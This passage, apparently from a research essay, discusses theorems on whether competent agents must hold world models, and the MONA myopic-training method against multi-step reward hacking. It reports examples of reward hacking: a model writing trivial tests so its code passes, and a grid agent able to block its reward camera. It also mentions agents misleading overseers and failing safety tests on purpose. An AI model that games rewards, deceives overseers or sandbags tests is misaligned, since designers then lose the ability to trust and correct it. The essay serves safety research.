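The poster also concludes that "Capability ≤ ability to understand the world and simulate it," and something like this follows for agents that meet the premises. For example, without other information, it takes about 100 trials to estimate a probability of 0.8 with a typical error of 0.04. An agent that bets as if it knew the probability that well must have got equivalent information from somewhere, and if nobody can get that information, no agent can reliably bet that well.

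The exemptions make the limit much looser for capability in general. A doctor can choose the better of two treatments without knowing either success rate accurately, and the robot carrying parcels down a corridor doesn't need to predict the traffic outside.

An agent also doesn't have to learn its environment in advance. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played. In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But these games are small and deterministic, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn as they act in domains that nobody can model beforehand, and that the speed of interaction then limits them. In a hospital or a power grid, the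 harm caused by mistakes would also limit them.

### Myopic training as a safety measure

Theorem 2 might suggest training a system to optimize only for its next step, as a simple precaution to keep it from ever acquiring a model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does propose short-sighted training for safety, but its purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent earns high reward through a strategy its designers would reject if they understood it.

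In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The model trained in this way earned a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

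This training does not keep a model out of the agent. Suppose that in the three-state process the overseer knows the transition function and sets r_A to the discounted optimal value of the next state, averaged over where the action might lead. Then

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v∗(s′) = Q∗(s,a).

In s1, the agent's one-step rewards are 8/15 for a and 5/15 for b. It learns the same six numbers as a far-sighted Q-learner, though it never looked beyond the next reward. If it took goals as inputs and learned from approval for enough deep goals, it could meet every premise about competence in Theorem 1. Farquhar and colleagues also note that agents trained myopically can have policies that work over long horizons. Theorem 2 exempts agents that are *competent* only at one-step goals, whatever the horizon of their training.

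The opposite inference also fails, because an agent can have a world model without having long-range aims. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method gives an agent an incentive at each step to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them. In another of their experiments, an agent on a grid can block the camera that its reward depends on and then score twice. An agent trained with their method might know that this works and still gain nothing in training from doing it. An observer who recovered that knowledge from the agent's choices would learn how the camera works, but not whether the agent intends to block it.

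Even with this protection, an agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and it may pursue hacks for reasons that didn't come from this training. If the approval depends on outcomes, hacking over several steps can return. The method can also make agents less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because those systems still posed limited risks.

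### What a stronger selection theorem would need

To show that ordinary performance implies a recoverable model, a theorem would have to use ordinary tasks instead of bets on single transitions. In such tasks, the same choices are often best under many different transition probabilities, so the theorem might only guarantee a coarser model that correctly predicts the results of whole skills. It would also need a fairer measure of failure for agents in unfamiliar environments, perhaps one that compares them with the best possible agent that is also new to the environment.

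Showing that an agent uses a world model, and not just that one can be recovered, requires a premise about more than performance, since the all-goals table meets any standard of performance. The theorem would need to limit memory, computation or training data, and prove that every competent program within the limit shares some internal feature. That feature could be a single component that governs every choice depending on a given transition, such as the transition probability that a planner stores and the table lacks. No published theorem appears to show that an agent needs such a component to be competent within such a limit.

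A theorem meant for safety checks would also have to account for agents that fail tests on purpose. It might assume competence only at the agent's ordinary work and use test goals that the agent can't distinguish from that work.
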